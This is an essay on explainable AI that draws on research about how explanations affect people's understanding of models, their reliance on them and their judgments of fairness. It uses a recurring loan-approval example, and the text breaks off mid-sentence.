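In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things in everyday life. He thinks most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although people who know a model well are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. He emphasizes that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

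Explanations are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the history of the foil.

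Suppose the refused applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" Her lack of a stable income, her recent move and her missed payment all kept her score down. The foil "approved" doesn't narrow these causes much, because it means only "not refused", and Lipton argued that answering a question of that form requires giving all the causes. A particular approved applicant makes a more useful foil. Lipton wanted the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, so the natural choice is the approved applicant most like her, who also has no stable income and moved recently but has never missed a payment. Since the applicants differ only in the missed payment, that is the answer to her question.

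Changing the foil changes which facts explain the decision, as changing the baseline does for Shapley values. If the lender approved her a year ago, when she had already missed the payment, and she asks why it refused her *this* time, the answer can only be something that has changed since. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that counterfactual explanations are contrastive in Miller's sense, because they identify the changes that would have led to the other outcome.

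Explanations are selective because people rarely want every cause, and they prefer abnormal ones. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals and because there was oxygen in the air, but only the seals seem to explain it, since there is oxygen at every launch. People also focus on deliberate acts. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious, and she later died. A stop at a bar and three events outside his control had delayed him. When asked to imagine that one of these had not happened, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar. The refused applicant may likewise think "if only I hadn't moved", because moving was her decision, even though the lender would have refused her anyway.

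Explanations are social because they are part of a conversation, in which a good speaker says what is true, relevant and clear, and leaves out what the listener already knows. An applicant who expected the missed payment to count against her learns little from a letter that mentions only the payment. She would learn more from hearing that the recent move gave the missed payment greater weight.

Miller's account is a good guide to what people look for in an explanation, but an explanation that satisfies them may not give them an accurate picture. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people tended to explain a patient's symptoms by a single disease even when they had information that made a combination more likely. In another study, people who explained a set of categories to themselves got better at sorting typical cases and worse at sorting exceptions. Miller accepts that a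 convincing explanation may win more trust than a more likely one.

Even people's preference for contrast is less uniform than his account suggests. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, showed laypeople written scenarios, such as a bank's refusal to lend a retired woman money to renovate her home, with six styles of explanation. Some styles listed all the causes, while others compared the person with someone who got the opposite result, with their own past, or with a hypothetical version of themselves. Participants did not generally rate the contrastive styles as the most understandable or like them best. Their ratings, which measure only whether people feel that they understand, varied with the reader and the situation.

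### Confidence without understanding

That feeling is unreliable even in experts. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), people watched three robots fetch food supplies by taking exactly the same steps. One robot explained its actions in ordinary language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed the numbers it used to choose between actions. People with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, and those with the background were more inclined to do so.

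In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools to examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The charts then showed a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

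On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. They were experienced enough to know that a person's income doesn't jump at 38 and fall back at 39, but several used the charts to explain away what looked odd.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave some of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the correct charts, but they were about as confident in the explanations and no more likely to voice suspicions. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy.

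Some participants had charts of a readable model that gives each input its own curve, and others had SHAP charts of a black box of similar accuracy. The first group answered questions about the charts more accurately and found the work less demanding. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, although the charts differed in design as well as in what they explained.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

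Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether people could predict a model's output and spot its errors in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple weighted-sum model. Some saw a version that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the price. In the main comparisons, every version gave the same rounded price for a given apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

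Before seeing the model's price, each participant guessed what it would be. People who could see the weights of the two-fact model guessed most accurately, while those who could see all eight weights of the larger model did worse than people who saw no weights. A completely open model can therefore still be hard to predict if it contains too much to take in.

The test of whether people could spot errors used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suggest that the weights distracted them from the odd layout, and that working out the model's price first may have anchored them to it. People who couldn't see the weights predicted the model's price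 for this apartment less accurately, apparently because they wrongly assumed it would reflect the odd layout.

The result held when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels. It disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual layout nearly removed the difference between people who could see the weights and people who couldn't. So openness doesn't have to make people worse at catching errors, but it doesn't direct their attention to the unusual cases where errors are likely. The experiments covered one task and one kind of model, with lay participants. Specialists might do better, since the researchers themselves could see from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they used this to design the test case.

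The structured review that Dodge and colleagues adapted from the Army also has people make their own prediction first, among other steps. People who followed it filed an average of 13.2 reports of flaws in the game-playing agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 from people who had the same explanations without the review. The team concluded that using an explanation is a form of learning, and that designers should think of themselves as teachers planning a lesson.

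A later study from Oregon State illustrates how a popular explanation can teach the wrong lesson. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, had 69 people predict the moves of an agent playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. They measured how bad a wrong prediction was by

error = |agent's score for its own move − agent's score for the predicted move|

where a move's score is the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing, in percentage points. If the agent scores its own move at 40 and the predicted move at 38, the error is only 2, because the person has nearly understood what the agent wants. Marking predictions simply right or wrong would hide this.

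About half the participants received redesigned explanations that included a list of the agent's top five options for its latest move. More than a third of them singled out the list as useful. The two groups' errors differed noticeably on six of the 17 predictions. On three of the six, the game continued much as before, and the old list was a good guide to the next move. On the other three, the latest move had changed the course of the game, and people with the list were significantly more likely to pick an outdated option from it. They had learned which options the agent preferred in one position, but not what would change those preferences.

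### Whether a false explanation can give understanding

The weights and the list of moves were both true of their systems, but people still made mistakes when using them, so truth isn't enough for understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether truth is even necessary. The question matters because surrogate models such as LIME's are deliberately simpler than the model they explain.

Fleisher calls the case against surrogate explanations the "rationalization objection". It includes Rudin's argument that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. Critics conclude that a surrogate only rationalises a decision, giving an account that fits the decision without describing how the system reached it.

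Fleisher replies that scientists learn from false models all the time. For example, physicists treat gas molecules as points that don't attract one another. No gas is like that, but the model helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion an *idealisation*, and Fleisher argues that surrogates are idealised models of a black box. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) answers Rudin similarly, arguing that science has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth, but she also wants to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. In a talk, Fleisher (2023) applied his view to the disagreement between explanation methods. Scientists use conflicting models of the same thing for different purposes, as when they treat water as a continuous fluid to study waves and as separate molecules to study evaporation.

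The lender's model illustrates when this defence works. The surrogate fitted to all eight applicants, 65 + 10·I − 30·M − 20·A, gets every score slightly wrong. Someone who learned it would still know that, on average, a missed payment counts most and income least, and would predict six of the eight decisions correctly. But it doesn't help an applicant who asks why her move made the missed payment count for more, because it has no term for the interaction between the two.

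The strong form of the objection succeeds only if we can't learn truths about one model from another that works differently. That is hard to believe, since it would also mean we can't learn about real gases from the idealised gas. The critics have a stronger case if they claim only that people who receive these explanations usually can't tell which parts are distorted.

Fleisher and Sullivan require that the simplified model's distortions not affect whatever the person is asking about. The person also needs a way to find out where the simplified model stops working. Physicists have measured the pressures at which real gases depart from the ideal gas model, but an applicant who receives three numbers from LIME normally has no such information. A developer could supply it by testing the simplified model against the original and reporting where they differ.

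Some experimental evidence supports the idea that partly false explanations can help. In a study by Kulesza and colleagues that Miller describes, people received explanations of why a system had recommended certain songs. The researchers varied how correct the explanations were and how many of the causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the best understanding of the system, though they took more effort. Completeness helped more than correctness.

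*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds a comparison with human experts, whose explanations of their work often don't match how they do it. Since people accept this in experts, the paper questions why they should be more sceptical of similarly limited explanations of AI. The comparison is a fair reason not to dismiss a system's results because its explanation is imperfect. It is a weaker reason to trust the explanation itself, since a trainee who followed an expert's inaccurate account might well make mistakes the expert would not.

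Even with a perfect explanation of the computation, people might not be able to predict when the system will fail. Its failures also depend on which features of the world the model has learned to track and how each component helps track them. Fleisher uses Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" for ignorance of these facts. He adds that removing it would not make a deep network fully transparent, because the features are likely to be so complex that they look arbitrary to people. A loan officer might learn that a network responds to some unnamed combination of addresses, payment dates and spending, and still not know which applicants it will misjudge.

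## Whether explanations bring well-placed trust

A loan officer has to decide whether to take a model's advice on each application without knowing in advance which applicants it will misjudge. The lender needs her to rely on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong, which is the appropriate trust that DARPA's programme aimed for. An explanation might make her trust the model more, and researchers have often treated higher trust as a goal of explainable AI, but the lender gains nothing if she puts more trust in bad advice.

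### More trust and better trust

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The officer may distrust the model but follow it because her employer insists, or think highly of it only because it usually agrees with her. Questionnaires about trust are thus a poor guide to how well people use a system. Raees and Papangelis therefore prefer the term "appropriate reliance", which people fall short of when they accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance).

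An explanation can reduce one of these while increasing the other. Suppose a lender tests its officers on 100 old loans, knowing which borrowers repaid. Its model gives the right advice on 80 of them and the wrong advice on 20. One officer sees only the advice, and an equally skilled colleague also sees an explanation each time. Their results might look like this:

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
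|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 6 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 | 6 |
| Total advice accepted | 66 | 82 |
| Good decisions | 74 | 74 |

The officer with explanations accepts 16 more pieces of advice than her colleague, so a researcher who counted only acceptance would report a large rise in trust. But half of the extra advice is wrong, and she makes no more good decisions than her colleague. She is also worse at telling good advice from bad. She accepts 85% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, while her colleague accepts 75% and 30%.

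Counting good decisions isn't a perfect measure either. An officer who accepted everything would make 80 good decisions, more than either of the others, without noticing any errors. That might be a sensible policy while the model stays this accurate, but Raees and Papangelis would not call it appropriate reliance, because the officer is merely complying. A proper test has to record separately how people respond to right advice and to wrong advice. Few researchers have done this. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. These studies tried explanations and other ways of improving it. Seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one, and six no explicit effect.

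### The average effect on accuracy

There is much more evidence on accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate experiments into an average. Participants made decisions that were either correct or incorrect. Each worked under only one condition: no help, advice from an AI system, or advice with an explanation. Because the experiments used different tasks, Haag put their results on a common scale:

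effect = (average accuracy of one group − average accuracy of the other) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Haag's main results were:

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
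| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.09 is very small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations would raise a group's average from 70% to 70.9%, for example. If the scores also followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations did nothing.

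The effect of 0.52 is much larger, about 5 percentage points on the same assumption, but it mostly reflects the value of the AI's predictions, because people with no help lacked those as well as the explanations. A company that compared its new explainable system with unaided staff could report an impressive improvement that came almost entirely from the predictions.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated a study as being at higher risk of bias if, for example, it did not report how people were assigned to groups, or dropped more than a tenth of the participants from the analysis. The four studies at high risk reported the largest gains from explanations. Without them, the average falls to 0.07, and the interval just includes zero. The 0.05 average in the most careful studies is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. This result makes a large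 average benefit very unlikely, but explanations may still help, since the interval reaches 0.14.

An average can hide settings where explanations help a lot or do harm. Haag estimated that about half of the variation between results came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Most of this variation came from a few unusual results, and with five of them removed, the average was 0.10. The kind of explanation didn't account for the differences. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but chance could easily produce gaps of this size. Haag suspects that the effect depends on whether an explanation suits the task, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

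The meta-analysis covers only decisions with two possible outcomes and explanations that people saw while deciding. It leaves out studies that measure intelligibility by having people predict the model's output. More importantly for trust, it combines accuracy on right and wrong advice into a single measure. It would therefore show zero difference in accuracy between the officers in the invented test, although one of them accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as the other.

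### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports an experiment in US hospitals that examined wrong advice separately. In the experiment, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

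The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from such models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. With heat maps that might have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference of about two points was not statistically significant. So the explanations did not protect patients from a faulty model, which is what hospitals might most want them to do.

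Heat maps are hard to read, but language models can now explain predictions in fluent prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted whether people earned more than a certain income or whether students would pass a class, and explained each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases, seeing the predictions either alone or with explanations in one of these styles.

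People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions, but no style of explanation significantly changed how often participants were right. The researchers found that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, as in the invented table. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing, but people took longer to decide after reading them.

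About 30% of participants who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same with neutral explanations and fell to between 22% and 24% with the two persuasive styles. That drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign that more persuasive explanations helped people outperform the AI.

Explanations may have so little effect partly because people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people they tested missed it. They concede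 that they hid it too well, and it was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice.

The decision times are more informative than the hidden instruction. When the AI agreed with them, people spent about 46% less time on their final choice, other things being equal, and changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases. This makes some sense, since agreement is usually a sign that an answer is right. But it means that when a person and a system make the same mistake, the person is likely to pay the least attention to the explanation and has almost no chance of changing the answer.

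### When checking is easier than doing the task

Skimming an explanation can be reasonable if reading it properly takes as much effort as making the decision alone. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. In their five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. An explanation that marked the route to the exit reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, because following a marked route is much less work than finding one, but it did not do so in easy mazes. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and people relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more by being right.

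*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), contains a similar contrast between two kinds of task. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation had not made them more accurate.

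The researchers then gave other participants logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answers were right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only its answers did worse than the AI itself, while people who also read its explanations did better:

| | AI's answer only | Answer with the AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
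| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Both parts of appropriate trust improved, which is rare in this literature. The AI's explanations also did better than explanations written by human experts; people given the experts' explanations were right 55.5% of the time. Each group had only 20 people, so the true benefit could be considerably smaller. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

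The tasks probably differ in how easily people can check the explanation. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of the question, and may notice a step that doesn't follow. To check a description of a visual pattern, the reader has to work out much of the pattern anyway. In another study with the same kind of puzzle, people who read the AI's written explanations corrected 16.2% of its mistakes. People who saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer corrected 37.5%, but the difference could be due to chance.

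A loan officer can check some parts of a model's explanation but not others. If the explanation includes a missed payment in March, the officer can look up the payment in a minute and catch a clerical error. If it also states that the missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 30 points, no record shows how much a missed payment *should* lower a score. To judge that, the officer would have to know how often similar applicants repay, which is what she wanted the model for.

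### Whether a good record is enough

If explanations add so little to accuracy on average, perhaps people can trust a system without them. The philosopher Alex John London defends this view for medicine, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out his argument before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because the drugs worked. London argues that they have the same reason to use an opaque system that has proved accurate. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because its staff can understand it, some patients will get the wrong diagnosis. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that other benefits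 will make up for this.

Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, generalise the argument into what they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a system's output if it came from a process that is reliable most of the time, even if no one can follow that process. Evidence that a system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, for example, can come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, from testing whether the results depend on some quirk of the model, from its past successes and failures, and from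 the judgement of experts, none of which requires seeing inside the system.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace such evidence. The method that produces a post hoc explanation may itself be opaque, so the doctor needs a reason to trust the explanation too. This is a fair criticism, given how often such methods fail tests of faithfulness, though it applies less to readable models and to counterfactuals, which the lender can check directly. And if a record of reliability can justify trust in an opaque model, as they hold, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method that has one. They do accept that transparency can help show that a system is reliable.

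### What a record does not cover

A record shows how well a system worked in the conditions where it was tested. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The comparison with aspirin is weak because an aspirin tablet has the same ingredients in both cities and doesn't change from year to year. Developers retrain models, and the population changes even if the model doesn't, so a lender that tested its model in good times knows little about how well it will work in a recession.

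Defenders of reliability sensibly answer that we should approve each system only for uses that someone has tested and keep testing it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This works best where mistakes are discovered quickly, but a lender may wait months to learn that a loan was bad, and it never learns which refusals were mistaken. An explanation can provide an earlier warning. If explanations show loan officers that recent moves are weighing heavily against applicants just after a large employer has relocated its staff to the area, the officers can ask for a new test before the defaults and lost customers appear in the records. Someone has to watch for such signs, which supports the conclusion of von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, that the people and institutions around an AI system need to be trustworthy, as well as the system itself.

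Hatherley and colleagues add that London's argument relies on the wrong measure. Drug trials usually measure whether patients get better, whereas tests of diagnostic systems often measure only whether the diagnosis is correct. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it. People sometimes reject advice from algorithms even when following it would give better results, especially when the algorithm seems opaque. A less accurate system that doctors use well could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that even if doctors' preference for understandable systems is only a prejudice, developers have a reason to respect it.

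The objection to London correctly shows that hospitals should test doctors and systems together, but it doesn't establish that explanations are the solution. When researchers have run such tests, adding explanations has usually made little difference. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The LSAT results show that explanations can improve people's decisions, but Haag's average suggests that hospitals shouldn't rely on this. Hatherley and colleagues mainly defend models that are interpretable from the start. Haag found too few studies of such models to compare them with post hoc explanations, so Hatherley and colleagues' claim that understandable systems may be better for patients remains largely untested. If explanations merely made doctors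 more willing to follow advice, whether patients benefited or suffered would depend on how good the system was.

A good record also doesn't establish that the system is right in a particular case. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines that the best heart surgeon in the world has left a sponge inside a patient. When a nurse asks why, someone replies that it must have been a good decision because the best surgeon made it. Nobody would accept this answer, even though the surgeon's record is a good reason to choose her for the operation.

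The same problem arises with statistics. Suppose the lender's model is right about 94% of ordinary applicants but only 40% of soldiers, because it counts their moves between bases against them. If 50 of every 1,000 applicants are soldiers, the model is right about 893 ordinary applicants and 20 soldiers, or 91.3% overall. An officer who knows only the overall figure would confidently refuse a soldier on the model's advice, even though the model is wrong about most soldiers. If an explanation shows that the soldier's recent move counted heavily, and she knows why soldiers move, she has a reason to overrule the model.

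The lender could instead test the model on soldiers separately, and it should. But it can't test every small group that might matter, and some cases are too unusual to have any record. Explanations are most valuable in these cases, if the officer reads them and knows enough to judge them.

Even a correct output doesn't settle what to do. In an example from Durán and Jongsma, a reliable system detects a premature baby's raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both are trying to put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability justifies believing a result but not, by itself, acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". Explaining how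 the system estimated the risk wouldn't settle the doctors' disagreement either, since they disagree about which danger to accept. It is a separate question whether the patient or the applicant is owed reasons no matter how reliable the system is.

### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins thinks it is a mistake to require explanations from AI, though he doesn't defend using opaque systems for high-stakes decisions. He compares the requirement to the trap in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. In his view, the purpose of an explanation is to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the decision. A loan officer reviewing a refusal therefore has to judge whether the model's reasons were acceptable. She might accept a high debt-to-income ratio as a reason but not the applicant's height. Robbins argues that if the lender already knows which reasons are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary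 program and doesn't need machine learning. If it doesn't know, the officer has no standard for judging the explanation.

Robbins concludes that institutions should use opaque systems only for decisions that need no explanation. One of his examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins says the program can't cause harm, since a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But he mentions in a footnote the worry that operators may stop suspecting cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. The program's strong record makes such over-reliance more tempting.

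The catch-22 is weak where it claims that a lender that knows which considerations are acceptable no longer needs machine learning. Its staff may agree that income, missed payments and recent moves are fair to consider without knowing that a missed payment should take off 20 points, or that a recent move on top of it should take off another 30. Machine learning can estimate these numbers from past loans. It can also produce models that people can read, like the three rules that CORELS found in the Florida criminal records, so a lender doesn't have to choose between an opaque system and rules written by hand.

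People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones in advance. An officer may never have thought about applicants' height until she sees it in an explanation, but she will know at once that something is wrong. Robbins allows that an explanation may point to a good consideration that nobody had thought of, such as an eye colour that indicates a disease. Researchers would then have to test whether the link is real, and he thinks they could then write it into an ordinary program. But he thereby concedes that explanations of learned models can be useful, at least to researchers.

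Part of his objection still holds. An explanation can improve someone's trust in a decision only if she has some independent way to judge the reasons it gives. People answering LSAT questions could judge them by testing each step of the argument against the question. People guessing a stranger's income from age, education and marital status could check little in a fluent account of why these facts pointed to a high income. A loan officer who reads that a recent move counted against an applicant can judge that reason only if she knows something about why people in her area move.

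## Whether explanations reveal unfair treatment

A loan officer who reads that a recent move counted against an applicant might also ask whether moving counts against some groups more than others. Many people expect explanations to answer this. *Beyond XAI* (2023) notes that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles on how explanations might make AI fairer. They found that the claims were often vague, lacked a moral justification for the kind of fairness involved, or overstated what the methods can do.

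People who say that explanations help with fairness may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Explanations might show whether a model used a protected trait, such as race or sex, which the law limits lenders in using. They might show whether the model treats groups unequally. Or they might make people feel fairly treated.

### Whether the model used a protected trait

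An explanation is most likely to reveal a protected trait when the trait is one of the model's inputs. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the Florida criminal records to predict reoffending, with race as one of its five inputs. For 23 people in the test data, changing only their race reversed the prediction.

The researchers then asked 160 people to rate the fairness of six predictions each. Every participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two were global and gave either the weight of each input or the reoffending rates in the training data. The other two were local and gave either the changes that would have reversed the prediction or the outcomes of people with similar records.

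Local explanations were better at exposing the predictions that depended on race. The counterfactuals were the most direct, showing for instance that the model would have made the opposite prediction about a man called Nolan if he had been white. But they lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already thought it unfair to use race, and about a third thought it fair or had no strong view.

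Counterfactual explanations also did not show most of the model's use of race. Race had some weight in every prediction, but an explanation mentioned it only if changing race alone would have reversed the prediction. That was true of only about 2% of cases, all close to the borderline, so a regulator who read 20 of these explanations at random would probably see none that mentioned race.

Knowing that a model uses a protected trait doesn't settle whether it is unfair. Deck and colleagues give the example of using test scores to predict success at college. Some applicants can afford training and a second attempt, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that knows an applicant's group can allow for this, while one that doesn't may misjudge the poorer group. A model that ignores the trait can also produce very unequal results, as the lender's model does.

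### Whether the model treats groups unequally

Among applicants with a stable income, the lender's model refuses only those who have both missed a payment and moved recently. Suppose 1,000 applicants with a stable income apply from each of two groups, X and Y. A quarter of each group has missed a payment, but 60% of group X has moved recently, compared with 20% of group Y. Suppose that within each group, people who have moved recently are no more likely than the rest to have missed a payment.

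| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a stable income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed a payment | 250 | 250 |
| Moved recently | 600 | 200 |
| Both, so the model refuses them | 150 | 50 |
| Refusal rate | 15% | 5% |

The lender can truthfully tell each of the 200 refused applicants that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment, or if she hadn't moved. It can add that she would still have been refused if she had the same record but belonged to the other group. A regulator could check all 200 letters, find every one accurate, and still not know that the model refuses group X three times as often as the other group. Someone has to calculate the share of applicants refused in each group to find that out.

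Deck and colleagues found articles that assumed approval rates must be equal across groups if protected traits have low importance. In this case, group membership has exactly zero importance, and the rates still differ.

How bad the gap looks depends on the measure. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) use a rule of thumb from US discrimination law that treats an approval rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. The lender approves 85% of group X and 95% of group Y, a ratio of 89%, so the model passes.

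Another measure, *equal opportunity*, compares only the people who would have repaid. Suppose 800 applicants in each group would have repaid, and the lender refused 80 of them in group X but only 8 in group Y. It would have turned away 10% of the good borrowers in X and 1% in Y, which is hard to defend. If instead nearly everyone it refused would have defaulted, it could argue that the gap reflects a real difference in risk. The letters don't show which is true, and neither do the lender's repayment records, which cover only the people it approved.

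### Finding a proxy

In this example, the recent move is a *proxy* for group membership, meaning an input that carries information about a trait the model never receives. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a way to measure how much information a proxy carries. Sharma works at Upstart, a lender. The method uses Bayes' rule:

odds of belonging to the group, given the fact = (share of the group with the fact ÷ share of everyone else with it) × odds before knowing the fact

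For a recent move, the ratio in brackets is 60% ÷ 20%, or 3. If the groups are equally large, the odds that a recent mover belongs to group X are 3:1, a probability of 75%. If group X makes up only a tenth of applicants, a recent move raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. The move is equally strong evidence in both cases, but a reviewer who looked only for facts found mostly in group X would notice it only in the first.

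Sharma therefore recommends setting a threshold for the ratio rather than for the probability. If a lender flagged an input only when it identified a group with 95% certainty, the ratio would have to reach 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants, and about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. Someone still has to choose the threshold for the ratio, which statistics alone can't determine. For example, credit scores differ between demographic groups, but practitioners generally accept them.

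Proxies can be easy to miss. A person's university may reveal little about their sex in most cases but a great deal if it is a women's college, so an average over all universities would understate the problem. Several inputs may also reveal a trait together when none does alone, and Sharma's test of single inputs would not detect this.

All these calculations require data on who belongs to which group. Lenders seldom have this data and usually estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. The estimates make the groups look more alike than they are, so a real proxy looks weaker than it is. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate. A lender that does not record race, so that nobody can use it in a decision, also makes it harder to find out whether its model disadvantages people of a particular race.

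### What explanations add to the statistics

The refusal rates reveal the gap between groups X and Y but not its source. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a method that explains the gap itself. It shuffles one input at random among all the applicants, runs the model again, and repeats this several times:

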